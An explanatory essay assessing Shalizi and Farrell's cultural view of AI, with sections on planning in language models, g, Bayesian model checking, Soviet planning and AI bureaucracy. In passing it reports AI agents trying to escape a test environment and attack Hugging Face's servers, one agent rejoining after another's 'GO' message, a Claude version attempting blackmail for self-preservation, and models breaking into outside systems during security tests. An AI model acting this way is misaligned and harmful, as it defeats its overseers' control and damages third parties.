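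Shalizi built his March 2026 talk on this distinction. He argued that generative AI retrieves and combines information by following formulas. Much of human culture is formulaic too, including oral epics, folk tales and scientific papers, and people pass formulas on as traditions. He concluded that generative AI is mechanised tradition. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since formulas can be useful. A chemist reading a paper, for example, wants to find the reagents where papers always list them.

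In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, an account of the talk that Shalizi recommends, Ben Recht (2026) quotes the line "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself" and adds that not having to think is often a good thing. He also describes an experiment from the same conference that shows how much formulas can achieve. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 186 people to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles, with AI versions. People chose the AI version 55 percent of the time without labels, 48 percent with correct labels, and 62 percent when the researchers swapped the labels so that the AI version was marked as human.

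The talk's slides, which DeLong reposted, also list what the machine leaves out: small or unwritten languages, secretive traditions and anything "genuinely novel". Even where text is plentiful, a model may learn only a tradition's external forms, without their significance to people. Shalizi called the result "incredible, and perhaps a disaster".

He also said that generative AI is not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". By that autumn, AI agents were solving open problems in mathematics, and he and Farrell had to explain how the agents did this.

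### The storybook that acts

Shalizi and Farrell (2026) gave their explanation in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, which *The Economist* published on 28 October 2026 and they republished on Farrell's newsletter on 16 November. They criticise both enthusiasts, who expect machine gods, and sceptics, who call language models "stochastic parrots", fit for little more than elaborate spellchecking. One enthusiast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compared some OpenAI agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great after the agents tried to escape their test environment and overwhelm the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

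They themselves compare language models with the oral tradition behind Homer. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics for hours. Lord showed that the singers had learned stock characters, phrases and situations, which they combined afresh at each performance, rather than memorising thousands of lines. The *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* almost certainly began this way. On this account, training a language model does something similar with nearly everything people have written and digitised, including mathematics and computer code. It turns Barzun's fixed store of intellect into something that can generate new performances.

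An agent combines a language model with what engineers call a harness, ordinary software that passes the model's instructions to other programs and returns the results as text. In mathematics, the model combines ideas and submits them to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, then continues from the result. In hacking, the model tries a possible way into a system, and the harness reports whether it worked. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell 2026) compares the whole system to a maze that reacts to reported outcomes, repeatedly and at enormous speed.

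Shalizi and Farrell find this "weirdly comforting". They cite the OpenAI agents that beat human mathematicians to a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They quote the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who described these agents as "wrappers" around accumulated mathematical knowledge.

The comparison is also meant to explain how agents go wrong. Following a paper by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, they describe a model as playing a role, working out what to do by continuing a story about, say, a helpful assistant. But its training text contains many other roles, and it can slip into one of them. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, its maker, Anthropic, traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent apparently stopped after realising what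 it was taking part in, but rejoined when another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. People now tell stories about what agents have done, and these can end up in the training text of later agents.

Shalizi and Farrell make large concessions in accepting that agents solve major open problems, act on the world, adjust to the results and can do harm that is hard to prevent. They call agents "far more than stochastic parrots". As recently as May, they had granted only that language models could be made to produce texts that "loosely approximate human reasoning".

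They still claim that the knowledge comes from human culture and deny that AI is an individual intelligence in the making. They also reject the hope of aligning it like a young mind, as Aristotle tried to moderate Alexander. They neither defend nor withdraw the 2025 denials of goals, reasoning and planning, and they don't explain how trying a proof, reading the error message and trying again differs from reasoning.

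### Planning a rhyme

Evidence against Shalizi's claim that language models do not plan was available three weeks before he published the claim. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. They then tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

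In one test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line, whereas a model that only improvised would not look for a rhyme until the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they inserted a planned word of their own in 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70 percent of the time.

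They also found two-step reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

The method has serious limits. It gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems. But Shalizi's denial was general, so a few clear cases are enough to refute it. He could reply that this is still just prediction, because predicting rhymed verse well requires looking ahead. That would explain how the model came to plan, but the model would still be planning.

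A third case supports him. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it produced the explanation people learn in school, carrying the one, which had little to do with its actual calculation. This is good evidence that a model's account of itself can be a kind of role play, even when the model did real reasoning that the account misdescribes.

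### From imitation to results

The claim that language models don't reason is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes result. Mathematicians were working towards a solution when OpenAI's agents found one first, so the agents can't have copied the finished answer from a library.

No library contained that proof. Lean can reject a bad step but can't supply a strategy, so something else had to find one. If a person had contributed what Claude did, people would readily call it reasoning. The proof also drew on much stored intellect, but so does any mathematician's work. Shalizi and Farrell themselves describe a brilliant mathematician reaching new ideas by assembling other people's insights, so recombining what others have written can't be what distinguishes a language model from a mind.

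The claim about scaling is harder to judge, because it was only about adding data and computing power to the designs of early 2025. Progress since then has also come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, this training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

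Shalizi saw the possibility. In another footnote to the April 2025 post, he wrote that one could deliberately "tilt" a model away from the distribution of its training text, and that the possibilities were "huge". A simple version of the mathematics shows why. Let p₀(y) be the probability that a model trained only on text gives answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. If training rewards success but penalises departures from p₀ with strength λ, the best new distribution is

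p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

Suppose 1 percent of the original model's answers pass. With λ = 0.2, the formula multiplies their weight by e⁵ ≈ 148, so about 60 percent of the new model's answers pass. With λ = 0.1, more than 99 percent pass.

An answer that started with zero probability would stay at zero, so the raw material still comes from human writing. But the new model favours answers because they work, even if people rarely write such things, so its output no longer fits Shalizi's description of a sample of the text that would follow the prompt.

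The contrast with a thermostat also fails, at least for agents. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. Similarly, a coding agent runs a set of tests, reads which ones failed and edits the program until they pass. The user chooses the agent's target, just as someone sets the thermostat. An agent also differs from a card catalogue, which does nothing until someone uses it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems while pursuing a task in a security test.

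Agents can also complete longer tasks than before. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Systems that work through long tasks by acting, checking and correcting themselves are no longer "very far" from most of the capacities that Farrell and colleagues required of an agent.

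Designing new goals is the exception. When METR asked models to invent new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In support of the cultural view, the literary scholar Ted Underwood argues that the rapid progress of the past decade came from imitating vast and varied collections of text and images, without anyone first discovering a general core of intelligence.

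### Libraries or librarians

Pursuing a goal as a thermostat does falls far short of having beliefs and desires. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call the cultural view "bibliotechnism" and test its claim that language models lack beliefs and desires by asking how a model's words come to mean anything.

They begin by defending it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare has derivative meaning, because it refers to Shakespeare only through what the biographer wrote, even if the copier ran by accident. New sentences can have derivative meaning too. A program that only swaps names in existing sentences might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because both the name and the structure come from human writing. Language models produce new sentences in a more elaborate way. Their text is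 intelligible because they were trained on intelligible text, and they would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably no human writer had used it for him. A stronger case would be a model that draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then discusses them, since the things named wouldn't have existed before. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but hadn't tested it thoroughly.

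Could the meaning come from some other human? They consider four candidates:

- **The workers who rated the model's answers.** But models without that training can probably do the task too.
- **The model's makers.** But then two identical models, one built to chat and one to measure the probability of sentences, would differ in whether their words meant anything.
- **The person who wrote the prompt.** But a random process might have produced the same prompt.
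- **The reader.** They think this is the most promising answer, but a reader can find the same meaning in marks that the wind has made in sand.

It would be simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who thinks this theory might be true should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have such states.

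The argument depends heavily on that theory. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or a particular kind of inner structure, can accept that talk of intentions is useful and still deny that the model has any. The Robespierre example is also weaker than it looks, because every fact attached to the new name came from human writing about Robespierre. But for an interpretationist, the agents of 2026 provide much better evidence than Marion Starlight did, because it is hard to predict what a coding agent will do next without saying what it is trying to fix and what it takes the error to be.

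Shalizi can reply that the agent is only playing a character who wants to fix the program. For an interpretationist, a role that guides action this reliably, over many steps and in response to new facts, is enough for the agent to have beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald don't think having beliefs and desires makes a system anything like superintelligent, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

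## Why he doubts that one intelligence could replace institutions

Shalizi thinks an AI agent could have beliefs and desires and still make a poor substitute for a market or a government. His reasons come partly from pieces he wrote between 2007 and 2012 on intelligence tests, Bayesian statistics and Soviet planning, none of which discusses AI. He and Farrell argued directly against replacing institutions with AI in their 2026 essay on bureaucracy.

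### Whether intelligence is one thing

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor of intelligence, now called g, that helps with every test. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" easily suggests that intelligence is likewise a single quantity, which engineers could increase.

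In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi argued that the usual evidence for g is worthless. Psychologists find g by factor analysis, a technique that summarises many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. If all the correlations are positive, a theorem about matrices guarantees a leading factor with a positive weight on every test, whatever produced the scores. Shalizi got a similar factor from data on cars. It rose with price, engine size, length and weight, and fell with gas mileage, so it roughly measured a car's size. The factor was a useful summary of these measurements, but it didn't cause them.

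His main example is a model that Godfrey Thomson devised in 1914. Suppose the mind has 500 independent abilities, each with a variance of 1 across people, and each test adds up 250 of them chosen at random. Each test then has a variance of 250. Two tests share about 250 × 250/500 = 125 abilities, which gives them a covariance of 125 and a correlation of 125/250 = 0.5. When every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, a single factor that accounts for half the variance of each test fits perfectly, even though the model contains no general ability.

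Shalizi simulated a messier version with 11 tests, 2,766 independent abilities and 1,000 imaginary people. Only three abilities contributed to every test, yet one factor described 48 percent of the variance, and the scores passed a standard statistical test for a single common factor. Over a thousand repetitions, the factor described an average of 29 percent of the variance, close to the figure of about a third that he gives as typical of real intelligence tests.

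He doesn't think the mind works the way Thomson's model does. Real intelligence tests fail the statistical check for a single factor that his artificial tests passed, so if anything the model produces too strong a general factor. He also grants that a real general factor is possible. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but is no evidence of what time it is.

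The pseudonymous blogger Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that Shalizi had left out all the best evidence for g. A LessWrong discussion, *g a statistical myth*, quotes Dalliard's point that people could still be ranked on a single scale of intelligence whatever the brain is doing. That is true, and the sum of Thomson's 500 abilities would be such a scale. But Shalizi accepts that psychologists can define and measure g, and objects only to treating it as a cause.

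The best evidence for g is that it hardly depends on which tests psychologists use. Shalizi wrote in a footnote that different sets of tests would give different general factors, which would agree only by luck. But the psychologist Wendy Johnson and colleagues had reported in 2004 that when the same 436 adults took three sets of tests, the general factors from those sets correlated at 0.99 or higher. Although the footnote looks wrong in practice, the finding doesn't rule out Thomson's model. In that model, with 500 abilities, total scores on two separate sets of ten tests would correlate at about 0.91. Longer sets would agree even better, because each total gets closer to the sum of all the abilities.

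AI systems show a similar pattern. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in 2024 that one factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. By Shalizi's argument, one can infer little about causes from this alone. But researchers can experiment on AI in ways they can't on people. When they train the same design with more data and computing power, many scores rise together, so scale is a common cause. It could improve several separate abilities, as good nutrition can in children, without acting through a single faculty of intelligence.

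Other people, not Shalizi, have applied the essay on g to AI. He comes closest in the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where he and Farrell call AGI "a loose notion in urgent search of an empirical approximation". The argument about g removes one reason to expect AGI but gives no reason against it, because an AI that got better at thousands of unrelated abilities would be just as useful, and just as dangerous, as one with a high g.

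### What updating beliefs can't do

Bayesian reasoning starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Rationalists, the community around LessWrong that shaped much early thinking about AI risk, often treat it as the way an ideal mind would learn. Many philosophers take a similar view of science.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argued in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that this view misdescribes even successful Bayesian work. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia, is himself a prominent Bayesian. They objected that the rule only shifts belief among the hypotheses present at the start, so the truth has to be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

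Suppose someone judging a fair coin considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 30 percent of the time or 80 percent. A head and a tail together have a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the first hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the second, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of 30 percent by about 1.3. If the odds start even, they reach about 800,000 to 1 after 50 heads and 50 tails. After a thousand tosses, the judge is almost certain that the coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, which is false.

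For large n, Gelman and Shalizi give the general result as

p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ p(θ) exp(−n(d(θ) − d*)).

Here d(θ) measures how badly hypothesis θ fits the true process, per observation, and d* is the lowest value any available hypothesis achieves. For the coin, d is 0.087 for a heads rate of 30 percent and 0.223 for 80 percent. Belief in 80 percent therefore shrinks exponentially, and the rule gives no sign that 30 percent also fits badly.

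The judge could discover the mistake without an alternative hypothesis, by comparing what the favoured hypothesis predicts with the actual tosses. A heads rate of 30 percent implies about 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, give or take about 14, but the coin gave about 500.

Allowing every possible heads rate would solve this case, but it wouldn't help if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. A judge who assumed independent tosses would settle on 50 percent and miss the pattern. Counting the switches would reveal it, since 1,000 alternating tosses contain 999 switches, while independent tosses would produce about 500.

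Gelman and Shalizi describe how this happens in practice. They modelled how income affects voting in the American states, at first assuming that the effect was the same everywhere. Graphs comparing the model with the data showed that this assumption was wrong. A model that let the effect vary by state showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi never calculated the probability that either model was true.

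Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agreed that such checks are essential but denied that they require going outside Bayesian reasoning. He suggested that noticing a pattern might itself be Bayesian inference by a mind with a vast stock of possible patterns. He also showed that a formal check can mislead. On 50 data points that followed a curve, one reasonable check failed to reject a straight line, while a larger Bayesian model that allowed for curvature clearly detected it.

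This is good advice for anyone who already suspects a curve. But someone still has to think of the larger model, and if the mind does this by searching a stock of patterns, it faces the original problem again with any pattern outside the stock. In theory, one could start with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, but no actual computer can carry out the calculation.

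Shalizi makes part of the connection to AI himself in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where he and Farrell complain that rationalists start from "strategic competition among rational Bayesian agents" and have only recently begun to think about what happens collectively. They don't repeat the argument about model checking. If that argument is sound, a superintelligence that only updated its beliefs could be confidently wrong for ever, however fast it calculated. But a machine could check its models too, and a coding agent already does something similar when a test fails unexpectedly. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to a popular idealisation of intelligence than to powerful AI.

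### The arithmetic of a planned economy

Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty* is a partly fictional account of the Soviet mathematicians and economists who hoped that computers could plan an economy. Shalizi wrote *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) for a seminar on the book at the blog Crooked Timber, and in it he worked out how much calculation such planning would have taken.

The method was linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. Planners give each product a weight, then look for the quantities that maximise the weighted total without using more labour, materials or machine time than the country has. With n quantities to choose, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guaranteed methods Shalizi knew needed a number of steps proportional to

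(m + n)^(3/2) n² log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of products, n, the work grows as n^3.5. Doubling the number of products multiplies the work by 2^3.5, or about 11. Accepting a less precise plan reduces the work only slightly, because the work depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error.

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. In 2012 a good program on a desktop computer could solve a problem that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different products. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities to plan, and the work grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, which turns one second into about a thousand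 years.

The characters in *Red Plenty* hope to avoid this by calculating only the right prices and letting factories trade. Shalizi replied that, as far as anyone knew, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no generally efficient method exists for problems with such costs.

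He also considered whether real economies have some special structure that makes planning easier. Planners could solve each part of the economy separately if the parts were independent, but they aren't, because every part needs labour.

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, long-standing advocates of computerised planning, have stressed that most products need few direct inputs. If each of 12 million products uses 100 others, a table of which product uses which has 144 trillion entries, but only 1.2 billion are not zero. Software can save a great deal of work by skipping the zeros, even in an economy where everything is indirectly connected. Making a plan consistent is easier than finding the best plan, so the point weakens Shalizi's estimate without refuting it. He acknowledges that his formula is an upper bound.

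Faster computers would help too. Shalizi calculated that cancelling the factor of 30 billion would take about 35 doublings of computing speed, or half a century at the traditional pace. With a million places instead of a thousand, it would take just over a century. But his estimate of a thousand years is for a single desktop machine. A million machines of the speed he assumed would need about nine hours if they could share the work perfectly, which they can't. The calculation is good evidence that the Soviet Union could not have done this, but much weaker evidence that giant data centres couldn't.

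In a LessWrong discussion of *Central planning is intractable*, one reader thought it very unlikely that an AI's most powerful way to optimise would be to work through our financial system. An AI could also do better than existing institutions without coming close to the best possible plan, since markets don't find the best plan either. Shalizi rules out settling for an approximate plan, but his formula covers only plans with a guaranteed distance from the best one, and firms routinely manage without such guarantees.

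His other objection is that planners have to decide how many towels are worth giving up for another diaper, and make similar choices for millions of goods, however much computing power they have. A firm can compare goods by profit, but a whole economy can't, because profit is a claim on what other people produce and an economy can't sensibly maximise its claims on itself. People disagree about how much each good should count, and no one has real preferences about 12 million products. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but whoever filled in the details would be making value judgements too. An AI might guess what each person wants far better than a Soviet ministry could, but it would still need some way of deciding between people who want different things.

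Shalizi values markets mostly for feedback, since producers learn from what does and doesn't sell, and no plan contained that information. He doesn't conclude that markets should decide everything, and he says they give the whims of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor.

Planners also need accurate data, but Soviet factory managers lied to them. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on the same history, mentions a researcher who complained of spending 90 percent of his time cleaning data. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made the deeper objection that much useful knowledge is local and unspoken and never reaches a central office.

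In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Shalizi and Farrell concede that language models can go "a remarkable way" towards joining up scattered records. Their example is paperwork in a Nebraska field office that becomes valuable when someone combines it with statistics from Florida and Washington. They cite a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. This would ease Hayek's problem inside large organisations, at least for written knowledge, but it would not help settle how much goods such as towels are worth.

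### Why officials are hard to replace

In *Cognitive Democracy*, Farrell and Shalizi (2012) argue that a society should use democracy to solve its hardest problems, since neither a planner nor a price system can be trusted with everything. They picture possible solutions as a landscape with many peaks, where higher ground means a better solution. Each person sees only part of the landscape and may get stuck on a low hill. People who think differently see different parts, so a varied group can find higher peaks than a group of similar experts. Markets waste much of this variety because buyers and sellers communicate mainly through prices, and hierarchies waste it because subordinates are reluctant to contradict their superiors. Democracy makes people with different views argue, and the more equal their power, the harder it is for a few of them to block a solution that would help everyone else.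 Even partisanship can be useful, since each side keeps exploring its own part of the landscape and is quick to find faults in the other's ideas. Farrell and Shalizi admit that real democracies fall well short of this.

The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies the same concerns to AI. It mainly criticises a 2025 paper in which Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier expected AGI to remove many of the limits that human attention and judgement place on bureaucracy. They describe several possible arrangements, including a "single, vast, AGI system" that would do all of a government's work through one interface, or a large staff of AI officials, each weighing trade-offs dispassionately. They accept that such a state might be inscrutable, drift from society's goals and leave people less free.

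Farrell and Shalizi think officials at every level have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Depression, for example, the Work Projects Administration was supposed both to stimulate the economy and to give the unemployed immediate help. In their view, the idea that one intelligence could replace institutions overlooks these choices. It treats a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out orders, whose only fault is that the orders get garbled on the way down.

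Farrell and Shalizi quote Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". For example, suppose one project would employ 1,000 people now and add $2 million to later output, while another would employ 600 and add $5 million. The first is better only if a job now is worth more than $7,500 of later output. A computer can calculate that threshold instantly, but it can't determine what a job is worth, because that is a political choice.

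This is their best argument because it would apply to any intelligence, however great. But it is narrower than it looks, because human officials don't discover the right value either. They settle on something tolerable, and an AI could do that too. The argument does show that handing the choice to an AI would transfer power to the AI, or to whoever instructs it, and could not be justified as a purely technical improvement.

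Their second argument is that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in unusual cases. For example, suppose 1 percent of benefit claims are unusual. A system that gets 99 percent of ordinary claims right and every unusual one wrong scores 98 percent overall. Another system that gets 97 percent of ordinary claims and 90 percent of unusual ones right scores 97 percent. Anyone choosing by overall score would pick the first system.

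A good official who meets an unusual case may realise that the rule needs rethinking. Farrell and Shalizi cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein's observation that an algorithm will instead apply the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner on public consultations, where a language model can sort thousands of comments into themes but miss the one that raises a problem nobody had thought of.

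Farrell and Shalizi say all statistical models face this trade-off, but how much it matters depends on the model. The agents that solved open problems in mathematics must be able to handle some new problems, but no computer can check whether an official was right to make an exception. Farrell and Shalizi's further claim, that models tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning, looks less convincing now that agents complete much longer tasks. Human officials also mishandle unusual cases, so a fair comparison would have to measure their mistakes as well as the models'.

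The third argument builds on the lesson from the Chicago grain grades that every summary helps some people at others' expense. China's leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have manipulated them in response. Under Mao, exaggerated harvest figures led the state to take grain that people needed to live on, and more than 30 million starved. If the leadership used reports from a language model instead, local officials could slant the documents the reports were based on.

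Better communication can have similar effects. The branches of the American armed forces use such different terminology that the Department of Defense has an office for standardising it. Language models would be very good at translating between them. But if the navy could easily understand an air force proposal, it would be better able to tell its allies in Congress what was wrong with it. Farrell and Shalizi expect this to matter but don't claim to know how.

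Some people have already acted on the opposite view. Shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, either Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to be eliminated anyway. The anecdote also shows a gap in the argument, since a government may use AI to replace officials even if AI can't do their jobs well.

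Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future, and offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. Yet they also make a strong prediction that AI, "including any plausible version of AGI descended from current technologies", can't replace bureaucracy as enthusiasts promise. Their argument about trade-offs supports this prediction if enthusiasts are promising government without politics. If enthusiasts are promising only a government that makes fewer mistakes with fewer people, whether the prediction is right depends on how AI performs in actual offices.
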